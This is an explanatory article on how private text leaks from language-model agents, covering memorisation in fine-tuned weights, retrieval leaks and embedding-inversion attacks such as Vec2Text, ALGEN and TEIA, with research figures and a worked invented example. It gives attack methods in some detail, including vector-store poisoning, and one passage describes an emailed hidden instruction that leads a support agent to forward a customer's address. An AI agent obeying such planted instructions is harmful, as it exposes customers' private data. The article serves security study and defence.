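# Training data leakage and embedding inversion in deployed language model agents

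## Where an agent stores private text and who can reach it

Training data leakage and embedding inversion are two ways private text escapes from systems built on language models. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training data leaks when the model reproduces passages from the text used in its training. To make documents searchable by meaning, software turns each one into an embedding (also called a vector), a fixed-length list of numbers that represents what the text means. Embedding inversion reconstructs the text, or facts about it, from that list.

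Both kinds of leak are older than agents, but agents expose more private text to them. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools, stored memory and retrieved documents. Lahjouji and Colaco recall in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) that the privacy question with earlier chatbots was what the model had memorised and whether it would repeat it, and that text could leak only through the answer, which a filter checked. An agent handles private text at many points before it answers. Parvez reported in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) that these two consumer products can access a person's emails, logins and calendar events, and some agents also report phone notifications.

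### From the mailbox to the vector store

In an invented example, a customer named Ruth Pell writes to a medical device company that runs a support agent. She says her insulin pump arrived cracked at 14 Calder Street, she needs another before an operation on 9 March, and she wants the refund on the card ending 0921. Her message arrives in the company's mailbox as plain text, and most of the steps that follow make more copies of it.

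Software first splits the email into chunks, passages short enough to search one at a time. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chunk that is too long obscures its main point, while one that is too short breaks up the sense. OpenAI sets a default of at most 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or piece of a word), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. Ruth's email fits into one chunk. In a long correspondence, this overlap puts most sentences into two chunks, so the system keeps two records from which someone might recover them.

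An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, then turns each chunk into its embedding. The length of this list of numbers depends on the model, not on the length of the chunk. According to AWS documentation, one of Amazon's embedding models produces 1,536 numbers, and a later version offers a choice of 1,024, 512 or 256. The embedding goes into a vector store, a database that returns the embeddings nearest to a query. A developer may never see these steps. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, for example, says that chunking, embedding and indexing happen automatically once someone adds a file.

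Nobody could read Ruth's address from a list of 1,024 decimals, but the vector is seldom stored alone. In the AWS arrangement, the same record also holds the chunk's raw text, because the language model needs the words to answer questions later. Anyone who copies the whole record can therefore read the email without inverting the vector. Inversion matters when the company has encrypted the text field, keeps the text on another machine, or passes only the vectors to a supplier in the belief that they reveal nothing.

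### How a search finds the email

Embedding models typically learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors of a pair closer and pushes unrelated ones apart, and after enough pairs, direction in this space tracks meaning fairly well. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. For vectors a and b of three numbers each:

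cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

Suppose the embedding of Ruth's email is (2, 2, 1) and that of a job application in the same store is (1, 2, −2). An employee asks the agent which devices reached customers damaged, and the embedding model turns the question into (2, 1, 2). All three vectors have length 3. The question and Ruth's email score (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. The question and the job application score (2 + 2 − 4) / 9, which is 0, so the store returns Ruth's email. Doubling every number in the email's vector would leave its score at 0.89, because the score depends only on direction.

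Real systems do the same sum over hundreds of numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could name. Some use straight-line distance instead, which AWS recommends for its own set-up. If every vector has length 1, both methods give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Neither formula includes a term for who wrote a chunk or who may see it, so any rule about either has to come from another part of the system.

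The search returns identifiers for the few nearest vectors, and the system fetches the matching text from storage. A second model often re-orders the candidates. The text then goes into the prompt with the employee's question, and the language model answers from both. Fetching stored documents and placing them in the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Facebook's AI researchers introduced in 2020. Ruth's email is now readable text again, and it goes everywhere the prompt is sent.

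### Memory, logs and weights

After a conversation, an agent may save a note such as "Ruth Pell, insulin pump user, operation 9 March." Agents typically keep this kind of long-term memory in an external vector database, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on attacks against agent memory, so the note gets its own vector. In the systems the paper considers, the current conversation triggers recall automatically, without any visible step by the user.

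Logs store even more. Lahjouji and Colaco list the traces an agent leaves before it answers, including the query it generated, the passages it retrieved, the arguments it passed to tools and its written reasoning. Any of these can contain Ruth's details even if the final answer omits them.

Private text is hard to delete because one remembered item can leave derivatives in several places. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists raw dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, shared stores and audit records among them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

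As a last step, months later, the company might fine-tune a model on its best support conversations, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The training software computes a penalty of −log p and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For most words, general knowledge of English lowers the penalty. But the fact that "Calder" follows "14" in this customer's address can't be predicted from general knowledge, so the penalty there falls only as the weights come to favour that continuation.

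The effect compounds over a sequence. If Ruth's name and address run to ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, it has a one in ten billion chance of producing the whole string. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 35%. A prompt containing the opening words of her email might now be enough to make the model produce the rest, and researchers measure memorisation largely by trying prompts of that sort. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes information fine-tuned into weights as among the most persistent forms of agent memory and the hardest to update or audit. The weights hold no separate record of the email that an administrator could delete, as they could a row in a database.

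Whether an email is used for training depends on the operator's policy and the account's settings. OpenAI does not train on business workspaces by default, but for personal accounts it may train on chats and remembered information if the user has left the model-improvement setting on. It does not train its general models directly on data from a connected Gmail account, except for text that the user pastes in, conversations sent as feedback, and anything that ChatGPT includes in a response. An email that ChatGPT quotes to the user may therefore be used for training. If the setting is off, OpenAI does not train on app data even when it appears in a conversation. Meta also offers an opt-out from training, according to its *Introducing Muse* (2026). Only the account holder, and not the people who wrote the emails, can change these settings. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech notes in KSL's *AI agents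 are only as good as the personal information you share* that an agent that reads an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed.

### Three routes to the same email

An outsider who wants Ruth's address could invert the vector. This requires a copy of the vector and, in the usual form of the attack, query access to the embedding model, which lets the attacker submit chosen texts and see their vectors. The attacker uses that access to train an inverter, a model that reconstructs text from its embedding. Vec2Text is the best-known example. The attack doesn't involve the agent, which need not even be running. The reconstruction may be exact, or it may get the cracked pump right and the house number wrong.

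In an extraction attack, the attacker prompts the language model until it produces a passage memorised in its weights. This can work only if the training data included the email or a text that quoted it. The state of the vector store does not affect the attack.

The attacker can also have the agent retrieve the email and repeat it. The search works as designed and puts the email in the prompt word for word, so nobody has to reconstruct the text. The agent then passes it to someone who should not have it. This is probably the easiest of the three to attempt, since it takes no machine learning and sometimes only a well-chosen question.

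A retrieved address and a memorised one look the same in an agent's output, so the company cannot tell from a leaked answer alone what to repair. Deleting Ruth's record from the store prevents retrieval from that store, but it does not affect a copy of the vectors that someone took last month or a model that the company fine-tuned in the spring.

### Who is in a position to use them

An ordinary user of the support agent sees only its answers. The user can try retrieval, and also extraction if the company trained the model on its mail, but not inversion, because the agent does not output vectors. This position is stronger than it sounds. The attacker in *Isolated but Exposed* works through normal calls, without access to the prompts, parameters or memory database, and targets another person's long-term memory with the help of a malicious tool that the agent invokes.

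Another customer on the same system has the same chat window and is better placed to reach Ruth's email. Suppose a software supplier runs support agents for two hundred firms and keeps all their mail in one index. A stranger's question then searches Ruth's email along with everyone else's. Cosine similarity does not account for ownership, so only a separate check of who owns each record can keep her email private. A search that skips the check will return her chunk as readily as the stranger's own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* rates the risk of exposure highest where users share a namespace (a common storage area).

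The operator of a hosted vector store receives whatever the company uploads. Lahjouji and Colaco use the security term "honest but curious" for a provider that follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should. If the company uploads readable text, such an operator can read it directly. If the company uploads only vectors, the operator has to invert them to recover the text, and it can also try to invert incoming queries, which are embeddings of what employees asked. Knowing which embedding model the company uses helps. The length of the vectors narrows the possibilities but may not identify the model. In the AWS documentation, a vector of 1,024 numbers could come from an Amazon model or either of two Cohere models. Some designs try to protect the data from the operator too. Meta keeps each Muse user's data on a separate virtual machine, and in September 2026 it announced a version,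 due later that year, that encrypts the machine with a key only the user holds.

Someone who steals a copy of the database gets a snapshot without any later queries, but can work on it for years with no contract restricting them and no access log recording what they do. Inversion works on one vector at a time, so even a tenth of the database is enough to expose the people whose text it contains. Tightening access after the theft does not protect them.

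A contractor or an intruder might have the model's weights, and so might anyone if the company published its fine-tuned model. With these weights alone, an attacker can recover private text only by extracting training data from the model. The conditions for extraction are the best possible, because there is no rate limit or output filter and the attacker can see the exact probability the model assigns to every token. With the embedding model's weights, an attacker can run unlimited queries and so generate as many pairs of text and vector as an inverter needs for training.

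### Confidentiality and integrity

Each of these leaks breaks confidentiality, the protection of information from people who should not have it. Integrity, strictly defined, is protection from alteration. A thief who inverts Ruth's vector leaves integrity intact, because every number in the store stays the same. Somebody who changes her delivery address in the store violates integrity, even if no outsider ever reads the record. Lin and colleagues treat confidentiality and integrity as separate but overlapping objectives. They also count accidents as integrity failures, such as when a summary turns a user's tentative remark into a fact.

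Security assessments often group embedding inversion with data poisoning, the planting of malicious text in a knowledge base, as data risks. Mu and colleagues do this in their account of threats to RAG, and the risk lists of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, use a similar grouping. This grouping is too coarse for choosing defences. For example, a digital signature on each record would reveal a changed address but would not stop anyone from reading the record.

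The grouping makes more sense for tracing attacks, because one kind of breach often makes the other possible. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, showed how reading can lead to tampering. They used exported embeddings to find the centre of each cluster in a database, where almost no genuine vectors lie, and inserted malicious ones there. When the inserted vectors amounted to about 1% of the database, they appeared in roughly 80% of top-10 results. With only a tenth of the vectors exported, the attack was still more than half as effective as with a full export. Tampering can also lead to reading. An attacker can send the support agent an email with hidden instructions, and if the agent follows them when it later retrieves the email, it may forward Ruth's address to the attacker.

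## Reconstructing text with a trained inverter

An inverter learns from pairs of texts and their embeddings, which anyone with query access can make cheaply. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced Vec2Text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* and put the cost of embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's service at $35. Earlier methods used the same kind of pairs but recovered much less of the text.

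### From loose words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a network to predict the words in a sentence, but not their order, from the sentence's embedding. They tested it on 100,000 sentences from books. One version predicted separately whether each word in the vocabulary was present. With the ALBERT embedding model, 96% of the words it listed were correct, but it found only 49% of the words in the sentence. Another version predicted words one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. It found 72% of the words, and 77% of those it listed were correct, giving a token F1 (the harmonic mean of the two percentages) of 74. Training on four times as many sentences, from Wikipedia instead of books, lowered F1 only to 72, so an attacker does not need text from the same source as the victim's.

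The embeddings also revealed information that no single word states, such as who wrote a sentence. Given 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a simple classifier using the embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as good at identifying the author as earlier methods of style analysis.

A list of words cannot distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice", and many of the listed words are ones like "the" and "to". Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, reran both versions on five embedding models and recovered fewer than 3% of the named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like). Their own method, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), trains a GPT-2 language model to write out the sentence. The vector takes the place of the first token, and the model predicts each token from the vector and the tokens before it. GEIA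 recovered about 40% of the named entities in a set of casual conversations and about 15% in text from Wikipedia. Given the embedding of a question about the population of Fresno, it mostly produced questions about the population of "the city", and it missed the name in seven of ten attempts.

A language model could have guessed some of this without the vector, and Li and colleagues measured how much. A GPT-2 model trained on the same conversations recovered 13% of the words when given only the first word of each sentence, and 23% when also given the conversation so far. GEIA recovered 60% to 72%, depending on the embedding model.

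### How Vec2Text searches for the text

GEIA writes its sentence in one pass and stops there. But query access also lets an attacker check a guess, by embedding it and seeing how close the result comes to the stolen vector. Vec2Text treats inversion as a search for the text that passes this check best:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model, and x̂ is the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e. If the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can be fairly sure that x̂ is the original text, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. Trying every text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ passages of 32 tokens.

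The search therefore starts from a guess made by a first network, the base model. This network learns from millions of text and vector pairs to generate a text from its vector, much as GEIA does. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, its guesses had a token F1 of 67, and none matched the original exactly.

The attacker then runs the guess through the embedding model to get its vector ê and subtracts ê from the target vector e. The difference e − ê gives the direction and size of the error. A second network, the corrector, takes the target vector, the guess's vector, their difference, and the words of the guess, and writes a complete new version of the text. A small extra network converts each vector into 16 token-sized vectors so that the corrector can read them in one sequence with the words. Morris and colleagues trained the corrector only to turn the base model's first guess into the correct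 text in one step, but it also works on its own output, so the attacker can embed the new version and repeat the correction.

In the following example, the texts are invented and the vectors have three numbers instead of hundreds. A thief has the vector (2, 2, 1), which encodes the sentence "Ruth Pell reports a cracked pump at 14 Calder Street".

| Stage | Text | Embedding | Target minus embedding | Cosine |
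|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | A customer reports a broken pump on Calder Road | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −1) | 0.89 |
| Correction round 1 | Ruth Bell reports a cracked pump at 40 Calder Street | (2.1, 1.8, 1.2) | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.995 |
| Correction round 2 | Ruth Pell reports a cracked pump at 14 Calder Street | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The corrector learns to associate such differences with edits because its training data pairs enough of them with the right answers. The example also shows that the last errors barely lower the similarity. After round 1, the name and the house number are both wrong, but the cosine is already 0.995. In a real run that Morris and colleagues printed, on a sentence about a German painter, a guess with a cosine of 0.99 had the wrong day of birth and the wrong town, and the next round corrected both.

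A search that keeps only one text per round can get stuck, because the closest text now may not lead to the best one later. Sequence-level beam search keeps b texts, where b is the beam width. In each round, the corrector generates b revisions of each text. The attacker embeds all b² results and keeps the b distinct texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. In the example, a width of 2 might have kept a version with the right surname and the wrong street alongside the one in the table.

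On 32-token passages, this raised the share of exact reconstructions after 50 rounds from 40.6% to 92.0%. At a width of 8, the widest in the paper, 50 rounds take about 3,200 queries per passage, which cost roughly one cent at the 2023 price.

Most of the attack's strength comes from re-embedding its own guesses. Without beam search, the full corrector recovered 52.0% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that was not given the embeddings of its guesses recovered 4.2%. An attacker using Vec2Text therefore needs the embedding model during inversion as well as training. The first guess hardly mattered, since the search reached 50.0% after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the base model's guess.

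### What length does to the results

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for GTR-base, an embedding model anyone can download, and two for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which they reached through its API. Their 2023 results used 50 rounds and beam search. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences, up to four words long, a reconstruction shares with the original.

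| Embedding model | Passage length | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 97.3 | 99 | 0.99 |
| ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 60.9% | 83.4 | 96 | 0.99 |
| ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 55.0 | 84 | 0.99 |

The usually quoted 92% applies to vectors made from 32 tokens of text, around two sentences, and not to the first 32 tokens of a longer document. The fall from 92% to 60.9% comes from changes in the embedding model and the source of the passages, not from length. The fall from 60.9% to 8.0% does show the effect of length, although the researchers used a separate inverter for each figure, one trained on passages of up to 32 tokens and the other on passages of up to 128.

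Some of that fall is expected because a longer text has more tokens to get wrong. If each token had the same independent chance of being correct, a rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens would predict about 28% at 81. The measured rate was 8%, so the inverter must also have become less accurate per token, as the drop in token F1 suggests. This makes sense because the embedding's length stays fixed as the text grows.

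The same pattern holds for texts unlike those the inverter trained on. Questions from the website Quora, which average 16 tokens, were reconstructed with a BLEU score of 95.5, and 66% were recovered exactly. News articles cut off at 128 tokens scored 14.5, though about half their words were right. Accuracy varies less with length for the search-based attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which doesn't use an inverter trained for the target model. Its token F1 stays near 50 from 16 tokens to 128.

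Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the Vec2Text experiments with the inverters the original team had released. They closely reproduced two of the three headline results, reconstructing exactly 94.0% of the GTR-base passages and 8.1% of the longer ada-002 passages. They could not check the third result, 60.9%, because nobody had released the inverter that produced it. When they ran the 128-token inverter on 32-token passages instead, it reconstructed only 4.8% exactly.

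So short text is not easy for every inverter. Both released inverters did best at the length they were trained on, and Seputis and Langerak could not clearly explain why the one trained on longer text did so badly at 32 tokens. This is weak protection, since an attacker can train a separate inverter for each range of lengths. The slowest inverter to train in the 2023 paper took about two days on four graphics cards.

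Results on unfamiliar text were harder to reproduce. The Quora score barely changed, but BLEU fell from 22.8 to 8.6 on a set of biomedical abstracts and from 32.7 to 14.7 on encyclopedia passages. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used several versions of the inverter, and they found sample sizes as small as 90 in the logs. The figures for long, unfamiliar passages are probably the least dependable in the 2023 paper.

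A store that follows OpenAI's default has chunks of up to 800 tokens, more than six times the length of the longest text in these tests, and this method looks unlikely to recover a chunk that long word for word from its vector. Agents also store much shorter texts. A memory note such as "Ruth Pell, insulin pump user, operation 9 March" is about a dozen tokens long, as is a typical search query. Vec2Text works best on texts of this length, and these notes and queries consist almost entirely of details an attacker would want.

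### Names, numbers and what the scores miss

A thief who wants Ruth's address does not need every word of her email. Take the sentence from the earlier example, "Ruth Pell reports a cracked pump at 14 Calder Street", and two imperfect reconstructions of it:

- "Ruth Bell reports a cracked pump at 40 Calder Street"
- "Broken pump, says Ruth Pell of 14 Calder Street"

If each whole word counts as a token, the version with the wrong surname and house number has a token F1 of 80 and a BLEU score of about 47. The version that gives her full name and address has a token F1 of 63, and its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the original. Both versions fail exact match. All three metrics treat "14" as one of ten tokens, with the same weight as "a".

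Exact match understates the harm when a reconstruction changes the wording but keeps the facts. Token F1 ignores word order and rewards common words, and BLEU rewards the original phrasing. Cosine similarity is an even worse measure of what leaked. It was 0.99 in all three rows of the Vec2Text results, while exact match ranged from 92% to 8%. The GPT-2 that guessed from a first word, without the vector, produced sentences with an average similarity of 0.63 to the originals. An attacker can use cosine similarity to rank guesses, but it does not show on its own whether a name was recovered.

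Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) reran GEIA and the older word-list methods in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Their results show that methods with similar token F1 scores can differ widely in how many named entities they recover. For one embedding model, the better word-list method had a token F1 of 57 on casual conversations and GEIA had 61, but the word list contained 1.7% of the named entities, while GEIA recovered 48%. On Wikipedia text, the word list had a slightly higher F1 than GEIA but contained only 2% to 3% of the named entities, compared with 12% to 17% for GEIA. A few later papers, such as *ALGEN* (2025), count named entities separately, but many results don't include this count.

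The best evidence on how well Vec2Text recovers names comes from hospital notes. Morris and colleagues took notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients, cut each to 32 tokens, and kept those that contained a name. The test exposed no actual patient, because the database comes with real names removed and other researchers had put invented ones in their place. From GTR-base embeddings, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names but reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly, so judging by exact match alone would miss most of the leak.

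Without any correction rounds, the base model recovered 11% of the full names. This suggests that the vectors already contained the names and that the search was needed to recover them. Reconstructions with errors can still help an attacker. For example, Vec2Text reconstructed one note about "Rhona Arntson" with the name "Rhona Arpson". It did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic", so the diagnosis may be less exposed than the patient's identity.

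Passwords are often not made of familiar pieces, as names are. Seputis and Langerak tested 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths, taken from a dataset based on a 2015 leak. Without any training on passwords, the 128-token inverter for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "josue12", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base inverter, which had done so well on Wikipedia, recovered none, although its token F1 on the easy passwords was 37, against 36 for the ada-002 inverter. Inverters with nearly the same token F1 can therefore recover very different numbers of passwords.

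It is unclear why GTR-base failed, though the paper mentions the model's smaller training set. Each password in this test was embedded on its own. A password in the middle of a long email would share its vector with the surrounding text and would probably be harder to recover.

### Commercial embedding models in 2026

The original Vec2Text tests covered only one commercial embedding model. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the unchanged method to two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to GTR-base. For each embedding model, they trained a base model and a corrector on 8.8 million web passages of up to 128 tokens. Training took more than 60 hours on five graphics cards for each commercial model.

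They then tried to reconstruct 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. General and health-related instructions came from a public collection of prompts, and a language model rewrote the general ones to make the paraphrased category. The other two categories were lines from Wikipedia and short pieces of code. The search ran for up to five correction rounds and kept one text per round, without beam search. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched the original after the researchers stripped whitespace and ignored capitalisation. The figures in brackets in the table are BERTScore F1, which uses a language model to compare the tokens of two texts by their meaning in context, on a scale up to 100.

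| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% (93.7) | 47.4% (97.9) | 31.6% (96.2) |
| General instructions | 11.1% (92.5) | 24.5% (95.1) | 18.5% (93.7) |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% (91.1) | 19.8% (91.5) | 12.6% (88.7) |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% (87.4) | 14.4% (90.7) | 9.9% (89.0) |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% (60.9) | 9.8% (67.7) | 7.0% (47.1) |

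OpenAI's newer model leaked most in every category. It also has the longest vectors, with 1,536 numbers compared with 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base's, but that does not prove that length is the cause. The models differ in many other ways, and on paraphrased instructions GTR-base had a BLEU score of 24.4 compared with Mistral's 13.8, despite its shorter vectors. Elaasar and Lopes did not isolate the effect of length by shortening one model's vectors and measuring again.

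These rates are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. In both earlier studies, Vec2Text reconstructed over 90% of short Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, but here it reconstructed 9.0% with the same embedding model. This attack used five rounds instead of 50 and no beam search. Its inverter was also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on texts of perhaps 15 to 20, the kind of mismatch that hurt the ada-002 inverter's performance in the 2025 reproduction. Nobody has yet run the stronger search on the two commercial models.

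Small differences in the table mean little. With 800 samples, the 47.4% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points from the choice of texts alone, and the difference between 6.0% and 7.0% on code could easily be chance. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each inverter from a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary between training runs. They used only this one attack, and a different one might rank the three embedding models differently.

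The texts behind the health result are prompts from people asking questions that contain words such as "symptom" or "therapy", not patient records. Many follow a formula like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete with little help. Elaasar and Lopes did not include a baseline that guesses without the vector, as the GEIA paper had done, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the text the inverter recovered from the embedding and how much it could have guessed.

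The missing baseline matters less for exact match than for BERTScore. A model that never sees the vector cannot distinguish one record from another, so it could hardly produce hundreds of different correct prompts. But the vector may have supplied little more than the name of the disease, with the formula filling in the rest. Mistral's reconstructions of paraphrased instructions had a BERTScore of 88.7 but a BLEU score of only 13.8, so a high BERTScore is compatible with mostly different wording. Some of that score may reflect only the similarity between any two fluent English questions.

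The study has no count of names, numbers or other sensitive details either. Its printed examples, which may not all come from the test set, show why such a count would help. The inverter reworded a sentence about a novel when reconstructing it from a GTR-base vector, but kept the city, the year and most of the publisher's name. It turned a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, embedded with text-embedding-3-small, into one about symptoms and treatment. Both outputs fail exact match, though anyone reading the second would learn which disease the person had asked about.

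## Inversion without training pairs or a known embedding model

Vec2Text needs millions of pairs of texts and their vectors, and access to the embedding model that produced them. An attacker who steals a vector store may be unable to make that many pairs, because the company that owns the store might run a private embedding model, the model's provider might have closed the attacker's account, or the attacker might not know which model to query.

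Several newer attacks need fewer leaked pairs or less access to the embedding model. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai et al., 2024) used 8,000 leaked pairs and did not query the embedding model, and *ALGEN* reduced the number of pairs to 1,000 or fewer. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* introduced ZSInvert, which needs query access but no leaked pairs. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) has the same requirements but uses far fewer queries per text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) needs only a large set of stolen vectors. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) still takes millions of pairs to train, but afterwards the attacker no longer needs the embedding model.

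| What the attacker has besides the stolen vector | Method | Queries to the victim's embedding model | What the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of pairs | Vec2Text | Before and during the attack | An inverter for each embedding model |
| Millions of pairs | Masked diffusion | Before the attack only | An inverter for each embedding model |
| About 8,000 pairs | TEIA | None | A stand-in for the embedding model, and an inverter |
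| Up to 1,000 pairs | ALGEN | None | One text generator, reusable against any embedding model |
| Query access only | ZSInvert | Tens of thousands or more per text | One correction model, reusable against any embedding model |
| Query access only | Zero2Text | About 2,180 per text | Nothing |
| Many more stolen vectors | vec2vec | None | A translator between two embedding models |

An attacker who can query the embedding model could get ALGEN's 1,000 pairs with 1,000 queries, so attacks that use a few leaked pairs matter most when the attacker cannot query the model. Those pairs could come from database records that still include their text, or from the attacker's own correspondence. For example, someone who had emailed Ruth's supplier would know what the emails said, and timestamps in the stolen records might show which vectors came from those emails.

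### Masked diffusion

GEIA generates a sentence from left to right and cannot go back to fix an early mistake. Xiao's method starts with a row of 32 blank positions, and a network uses the stolen vector to predict a token for every position at once. The network then repeats the prediction with its own earlier output as context, for eight passes in total. It has about 78 million parameters, roughly a third as many as each of Vec2Text's two networks.

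On 32-token texts, the best result was 81.3% of tokens correct, with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. That is about six wrong tokens per text on average. The other embedding models gave 75% to 79%. Xiao did not count names or numbers separately, so it is unclear how often a house number would be wrong.

The masked diffusion attack never re-embeds its guesses, which is unusual for a method this accurate. Vec2Text loses most of its exact reconstructions without that step. Because masked diffusion skips it, a provider that limits queries or watches for suspicious ones could interfere only while the attacker is collecting the roughly 2 million training samples. This advantage matters most for embedding models available only as a hosted service, but Xiao's tests used only models that anyone can download and run without limits.

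### A few leaked pairs

An attacker who cannot invert the victim's vectors directly can convert them into vectors from a different embedding model that the attacker owns and has already learned to invert. ALGEN does this with a single matrix. The attacker first trains a text generator, without involving the victim, on 150,000 public texts and their vectors from the attacker's own model. This training takes about three hours on one graphics card.

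The leaked pairs come in next. The attacker runs the leaked texts through the attacker's own model, so that each text has two vectors, v from the victim's model and a from the attacker's. ALGEN looks for the matrix W that brings the v vectors as close as possible to the a vectors, by minimising the sum of |aᵢ − vᵢW|² over all the pairs. The solution is a standard formula:

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

The rows of V are the victim's vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's. Suppose each vector has two numbers and two texts have leaked. The victim's model gives them the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's model gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W, which maps the victim's vectors to the attacker's, is then a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation. It turns a stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6), from which the attacker's generator writes a text.

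*ALGEN* measures results mainly with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. On 200 web texts, the score passed 20 with 30 leaked pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it reached 38 to 46 depending on the embedding model, and 41 for both OpenAI models tested. Vec2Text trained on the same 1,000 pairs stayed below 20.

The evidence is also weak for the paper's claim that a single pair is enough for a partly successful attack, since the score with one pair was about 10 and random vectors scored 7. The claim is doubtful on mathematical grounds too. When there are fewer pairs than numbers in a vector, many matrices fit the pairs perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest entries. With one pair, this matrix turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the generator would produce much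 the same text for all of them.

More than 1,000 pairs would add little, because the generator now limits the attack. It scores only 54 even on vectors from the attacker's own model, which need no conversion. A better generator would therefore probably improve the attack more than extra leaked data would.

The generator also does worse on unfamiliar text. After training on general web text, it scored 15 to 22 on passages from a search engine, about a quarter less than a generator trained on such passages. Even in familiar text, named entities were hard to recover, with an overall F1 of 20 to 24. For OpenAI's embeddings, F1 was 34 for organisations but only about 14 for dates and 15 for plain numbers. An attacker using ALGEN on Ruth's email would be more likely to learn the company's name than the date of her operation.

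Text in other languages leaks in a way that word-overlap scores miss. A generator trained only on English often writes an English version of a French original. For example, it turned a French definition of an organic compound into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Such an output scores low until someone translates it back into French, although an English-speaking attacker might find it more useful than the original.

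TEIA, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses leaked pairs to build a surrogate, or stand-in, for the victim's embedding model. The surrogate combines an embedding model that anyone can download with an adapter, a small layer that converts its vectors into the victim's format. The adapter is trained so that the surrogate's vector for each leaked text is close to the real one, and any two leaked texts are about as similar to each other as they are in the victim's model. At the same time, it is trained to make the surrogate's vectors for outside texts hard to distinguish from real ones for a separate network, called a discriminator, that is trained to tell them apart.

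The attacker can then run any amount of public text through the surrogate and train an inverter on the results. Against OpenAI's ada-002, with 8,000 leaked pairs of short Wikipedia-based texts, TEIA had a ROUGE-L of 22, compared with 14 for GEIA trained on the leaked pairs alone. Huang and colleagues also ran the attack with the real embedding model in place of the surrogate. Measured by similarity of meaning, the surrogate version did about half as well with 2,000 pairs, about 77% as well with 8,000, and equally well with 16,000. The choice of starting model for the surrogate made little difference, so the attacker did not have to know which model the victim used.

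TEIA's most alarming result comes from the first sentences of hospital notes in MIMIC-III. With 4,000 leaked notes, it recovered the patient's age in 98.8% of cases, the disease in 79% and the sex in 99.5%. GEIA, trained on the same leaked notes, recovered the sex almost as often (94.7%), but the age in only 7.8% of cases and the disease in 19%, so the surrogate made a real difference for age and disease. These opening sentences tend to follow a formula of age, sex, history and complaint, which the inverter would have learned from the leaked notes because they came from the same database.

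TEIA did worse on longer sentences, with a ROUGE-L of 13 against ada-002 on news text averaging 28 words. It also seems to need more pairs than ALGEN. When Kim and colleagues gave both methods 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text, TEIA scored 5 to 7 and ALGEN scored 14 to 16.
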